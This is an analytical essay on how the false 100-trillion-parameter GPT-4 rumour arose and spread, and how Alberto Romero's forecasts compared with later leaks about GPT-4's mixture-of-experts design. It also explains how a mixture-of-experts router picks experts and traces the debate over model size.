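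Romero says the denial came "soon after" his article, but the surviving dates suggest that Altman denied the claim before Romero published it. *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021) announced the event for 5 September. A blog that later reposted the opening of Romero's article dates it to 11 September, when it appeared on Towards Data Science. Romero may have published it elsewhere a few days earlier, or he may have misremembered. Even if the denial came first, he may not have known about it when he published, and he does not say when he found out.

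Romero corrected the figure in April 2022. In *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here’s What We Know About It*, Romero (2022) wrote that Altman had said "for sure" that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. He explained that he had kept quiet because Altman had asked participants to be discreet, but he thought seven months was "a reasonable time margin".

Keeping a confidence is a poor reason for leaving a false headline uncorrected, though it would have been a good one for not passing on Altman's other hints. Romero could have added a line saying that the number came from a hardware supplier and that he no longer trusted it, without mentioning Altman. His silence also protected little, because The Decoder had reported the denial in 2021 and the news had reached OpenAI's developer forum. There, daveshapautomator's thread *Rumor* discussed a GPT-4 "500x larger, available in a few years", the same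 two phrases Romero had used. The first person to reply on the subject said that Altman had apparently contradicted it.

That thread also shows that an unofficial denial settled little. The person who started it first acknowledged that the Cerebras claim might be "a misunderstanding or mere speculation", then wondered whether Feldman had accidentally revealed a secret. Altman bears some responsibility for this, because he had the authority to end the rumour with one public sentence but instead had the attendee's notes removed.

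### The circles

By the middle of 2022 people were sharing a picture on social media with a small circle for GPT-3 and an enormous one for GPT-4. Romero first saw a version well before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the picture spread far more widely after that release. Two examples that he reproduces had 5 million views between them on Twitter, fifty times as many as his original article. People copied the picture from site to site with little checking. On a forum for students of machine learning, Juan_Olano posted it with the comment "Amazing" and cited a LinkedIn post as the source. Someone who replied began to work out how much memory such a model would need. At 32 bits per parameter, storing the model would take 400 terabytes, the combined memory of 5,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

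An interviewer asked Altman about the picture in January 2023. He called the claim "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he also said the rumours had been going "for like six months at this volume" and that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be".

Fridman, like Romero, blamed himself for the picture. When he interviewed Altman shortly after GPT-4's launch, he said that the meme came from a journalist's snapshot of a presentation he gave in 2020, and that he felt horrible about it. Both accounts can be true. The image may have come from Fridman's talk, while the claim that OpenAI planned such a model came from Feldman, and Romero was the first to put that claim in a headline.

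### How much blame Romero bears

Romero published his apology between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He probably wrote it before Altman's January interview, since he would hardly have left the interview out of an essay on this subject. He begins by plainly admitting that he is "responsible" for the false statement going viral, but later softens this to "at least in part".

Romero's defence is that he corrected the record and readers took no notice, and much of this is true. His April 2022 correction had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article. He added a notice to the original saying that it was outdated. That November he rejected the figure again in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley* (Romero, 2022) and linked to that article from the notice. He also started correcting people individually. His apology had some effect, as another newsletter writer replied that he had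 spread the number too and had now updated three old posts.

But the corrections were weaker than the original claim. The title of the April article doesn't mention the false number, and in the text Romero says he had "hypothesized" it, although his headline had said "will have". The newsletter edition of the November article was only for paying subscribers, though he also published it on Medium. The old headline was still circulating on 1 November 2022, when a blogger reposted it with the opening paragraphs and no warning that the claim was false. Romero can fairly say that the blogger ignored his notice, but an editor would say he should have changed the headline, because that was the part people copied.

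He also expects too much of the people who saw the circles. He says he was convinced they would follow "the breadcrumbs to the original source" and find his notice there, yet he complains in the same essay that most of the posts gave no sources, so someone who saw an unsourced picture on LinkedIn had nothing to follow. The people who made and reposted the graphics in the winter of 2022, when a quick search would have turned up the denial, deserve more of the blame for the millions of views than Romero does. He is responsible for the headline and for leaving it uncorrected during the seven months in which he believed it was wrong.

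One reader had told him that he spent too long "building up the hype before deflating it". Romero only partly accepted this. He argued that there is nothing wrong with attractive topics if he treats them with integrity, and that a writer who covers only dull ones will have no readers. But he was more careful to label what he knew in a later essay, where he put GPT-4's size at about a trillion parameters, called the figure a rumour and noted that the real number was "officially undisclosed".

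## How Romero's forecasts compared with the launch and later leaks

Romero had predicted a text-only model, but on launch day OpenAI announced that GPT-4 accepted images. OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, so anyone checking his forecasts about them has to rely on leaks, which vary widely in quality.

Romero made five forecasts in *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here’s What We Know About It*, the April 2022 article in which he also withdrew the 100-trillion figure. He says where he relied on hints Altman gave at the online meetup in 2021.

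| Prediction | What Romero based it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 175 to 280 billion parameters | Altman's hint that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 | Wrong if the leaks are true |
| Compute-optimal training | DeepMind's Chinchilla result, and Altman's hint that GPT-4 would use far more compute | Unknown |
| Text only | Altman's direct statement | Wrong |
| Dense | OpenAI's earlier models, and Altman's hint about size | Wrong if the leaks are true |
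| Better aligned than GPT-3 | OpenAI's work on human feedback | Right |

Romero's alignment forecast was his safest. OpenAI had already built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, so he only had to assume that the company would continue this work. The launch tests support his forecast, even though OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a later model than GPT-3.

Altman may have described the plan for images accurately when he spoke. According to one leaked account, OpenAI added the vision component to the text model and trained it on about 2 trillion more tokens. Most users could not try image input at launch, but Romero's forecast was about the model itself.

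Romero's forecasts of GPT-4's release date were too early. In April 2022 he passed on estimates that it would come out around July or August. By November he had heard from several sources that it would come between December and February, and it arrived only two weeks after that period ended.

### The evidence on GPT-4's size

The first specific figure after the launch came on 24 March 2023, when Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The figure appeared in a single sentence of a long article about Musk's break with OpenAI. Semafor had interviewed eight people who knew about the break, but it didn't attribute the figure to any of them, and OpenAI declined to comment.

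George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a more detailed account that June in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Commoditizing the Petaflop*. He described GPT-4 as an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in total. Hotz didn't work for OpenAI and didn't say who had told him. He claimed to know "some rough numbers on the weights" and less about the training. The hosts asked their audience not to obsess over this part because it was "mostly rumor".

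Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the AI software PyTorch at Meta, backed Hotz on 20 June. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), he wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud. His support shows that well-connected engineers took the figure seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because he and Hotz may have heard the figure from the same person.

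Patel and Wong (2023) published the fullest account on 10 July in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for SemiAnalysis subscribers that drew on "many sources". By the next day the details were on Twitter. As The Decoder listed them, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which were in use at a time. The total agrees with Hotz's, but the number of experts does not. Hotz's 220 billion may have been a garbled version of the 222 billion parameters in the two experts in use. That is only a guess, but it would explain why the totals agree.

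In March 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, came closer than anyone else to confirming the number. He told his company's annual conference that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*. Huang did not name GPT-4 in that sentence, though AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported the remark as if he had. One of his slides referred to a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) of the same size, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that this was GPT-4.

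Like Feldman in 2021, Huang was presenting new hardware when he quoted the figure. He had a better basis for it, because the model already existed and his company had supplied OpenAI since 2016. But he could have taken the number from the SemiAnalysis leak, as others did.

OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-4's size since. A summer 2026 article about GPT-6 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, still gave 1.8 trillion parameters as an estimate. A total of roughly that size is probably right, because many informed people have repeated it and no one in a position to know has offered a different one. The number of experts in the model is less certain.

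### How a router chooses experts

Hotz said OpenAI had trained "the same model eight times" and then applied a little trick. Romero adopted this description in *GPT-4’s Secret Has Been Revealed*, his 2023 essay responding to the leak. He called GPT-4 eight smaller models "cleverly put together", with each expert trained for its own areas, tasks or data. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's well-documented gpt-oss-120b, work differently.

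A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first updates the list using the text before the token. Then a feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters, transforms it further. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many of these blocks side by side, called experts, and a small router selects which ones to use.

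In gpt-oss-120b the representation $x$ has 2,880 numbers, and each layer has 128 experts. The model card from OpenAI gives the procedure. The router turns $x$ into a score $s_i$ for each expert by a linear projection, keeps the set $T$ of the four highest-scoring experts, and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$ in proportion to their scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i\,E_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

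If the four best scores were 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the experts would get weights of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The layer doesn't use the other 124 experts for this token. Each layer has its own router and its own 128 experts, so the model repeats this selection in all 36 layers, and the next token can go to entirely different experts. Each token uses about 4% of the model's parameters.

An expert of this kind is a component of one layer and could not write a sentence by itself. If GPT-4 has the design in the SemiAnalysis leak, the 111 billion parameters in each "expert" are the sum of separate blocks of about 0.9 billion, one in each of 120 layers. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs in every layer. Training normally shapes the router and the experts together, without anyone assigning subjects such as law or poetry to particular experts. Chintala had heard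 that OpenAI trained the experts on different data, which is possible, but they would still have to work as parts of a single network.

### What the leaked numbers do to the forecasts

If GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, the figure Romero published in 2021 was about 57 times too high, and his revised range from 2022 was 6 to 10 times too low.

The second error is smaller if one counts only the parameters used for each token. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each make 222 billion, and copies of the leaked details add about 55 billion for attention, which every token uses. The total is about 277 billion, just inside the top of Romero's range. He did not foresee this, because he expected a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. But he based the range mostly on cost, and his estimate was close for the amount of computation per token.

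Romero's forecasts on size and density were linked, because he concluded from Altman's hint about size that OpenAI had no use for sparsity, the general term for designs that leave most parameters idle. This was reasonable if the hint was reliable, but it may not have been, because OpenAI had almost a year between the meetup and the end of GPT-4's training to change its plans.

Even with the leaks, it is unknown whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 compute-optimally. Romero expected about 5 trillion training tokens, while the leaked figure is 13 trillion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives an optimum of 36 trillion tokens if all 1.8 trillion parameters count, but 5.5 trillion if only the 277 billion active for each token do. GPT-4 therefore had either far too few tokens or more than twice as many as it needed. DeepMind derived the rule from dense models, and it doesn't specify which count to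 use for a mixture of experts. Patel and Wong add that a company has good reason to train well past the optimum when many people will use the model, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

Romero also expected OpenAI to use a new method, developed by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, that finds the best training settings on a small model and applies them to a large one. The researchers had used it to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that matched the original 13-billion-parameter model. OpenAI reported predictable scaling at the launch, which is consistent with this forecast, but did not say whether it had used the method.

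Romero correctly predicted that training compute would rise steeply, but his estimate of 10 to 20 times as much as for GPT-3 was too low. With 277 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly 70 times as much as for GPT-3.

### *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*

Hotz had said in his interview that companies hide things that are "not that cool", and Romero based his June 2023 essay on that idea. He argued that OpenAI had concealed GPT-4's design because it was unoriginal, an "old trick" that Google engineers had first made work in 2021, and that the model was hardly a technical breakthrough.

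Romero told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that the story was still a rumour and that none of its sources worked at OpenAI, although he found it very plausible. He asked OpenAI for comment and got no answer. He also insisted that GPT-4 was exactly as good as its users said, whatever was inside it.

According to Romero, OpenAI gained three things from its silence. People imagined a model more powerful than the real one, which helped the company persuade governments that AI needed regulating. Google, Anthropic and open-source developers could not copy the method. And the public kept believing in a very fast pace of progress that GPT-4 did not justify.

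The second of these is hard to reconcile with the rest. If rivals could have used the method, OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide it, even though the idea behind it was old. Romero replies that OpenAI had no "moat", or lasting advantage that others couldn't reproduce. But a company without one has more reason to keep quiet, since secrecy is then most of its protection. Patel and Wong saw the same motive, writing that OpenAI kept the architecture closed "because what they've built is replicable", not because of existential risk. They also called the engineering amazing. Their account undermines OpenAI's safety reason but supports the competitive one, which Sutskever had put first.

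In his 2022 article, Romero wrote that the benefits of mixtures of experts "diminish on very large models", and he gave GPT-4 little chance of being one. That is evidence against him on this point, because if OpenAI made the design work at 1.8 trillion parameters, it had learned something that he and probably many others did not expect. The idea was public and, according to The Decoder, nearly 30 years old, but a rival still had to decide whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on it.

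The design also let OpenAI serve a model with more than a trillion parameters on Nvidia's older A100 chips, a benefit the essay doesn't mention. Most of GPT-4's parameters stay idle for any given token, whereas a dense model must read every parameter from the chips' memory. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters come to 2 terabytes per token, or roughly 67 terabytes a second at the 33 tokens a second that Patel and Wong estimate the fastest readers need. They calculate that even a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cannot do this.

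Romero went beyond the leaks when he claimed that GPT-4 led the benchmarks "simply" because it was eight models instead of one. He also went beyond them in suggesting that eight copies of Meta's LLaMA tied together might compete with GPT-4, and that open-source developers were perhaps closer than he had thought. Models joined after training lack the routing inside each layer that the experts and router learn together.

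Romero's claim that OpenAI profited from the mystery is better supported. Altman knew by January 2023 what GPT-4 could do, and he let the speculation continue for two more months. But he also said publicly that January that people would be disappointed, which would tend to lower expectations. Romero treats this warning as honesty and the silence as "subliminal" promotion, so his claim is hard to test because it can accommodate both. He also mentions the "ridiculous" 100-trillion graphics without saying that the number came from his own headline.

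### Romero on size, before and after

Romero's view of parameter counts changed several times in these years. In October 2022, he argued in *Ultra-Large AI Models Are Over* (Romero, 2022) that AI companies had reasons to stop pursuing very large models as a core research goal, though he acknowledged that new ones would still appear. The scaling race "was intense and then stopped", he wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge. Two months earlier, OpenAI had finished training a model that was about ten times the size of GPT-3, if the leaks are right. The race had continued without his knowledge, which illustrates how secrecy harms outsiders better than most of the examples in his essays on OpenAI.

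The following April, Altman said much the same as Romero had. Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune that Altman thought "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. A week later Romero (2023) subtitled *Size Doesn't Matter* "The era of large AI models is over" and opened it with "Just kidding". He now wrote that size definitely mattered for language models and that steady growth in parameters had been the dominant trend of the past five or six years. He cited the increase from GPT-2's 1.5 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion and GPT-4's rumoured trillion. Two months later, Hotz's account implied that GPT-4 was not a dense model like the other two, so its parameter count was a poor comparison with theirs.

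In July, Romero (2023) included "GPT-4 demystified" among his five picks of the week in *What You May Have Missed #36*, seven days after the SemiAnalysis report. In a later essay, he described companies making models up to 100 times smaller and concluded that the first ones had been "seriously underoptimized" and should never have cost so much. He had made a similar point in April 2022, when he called models undertrained and oversized.

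Altman's remark and Romero's joke can both be right, because size and training compute no longer have to grow together. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that a company that expects to spend heavily on running a model does better to train a smaller one on more text. The company can also use distillation, which trains a small model to match an existing large one. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Llama 3's took far more compute to train. Developers of mixture-of-experts models now commonly give two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 770 billion total and 49 billion active for Tencent's Hy4, from November 2026.
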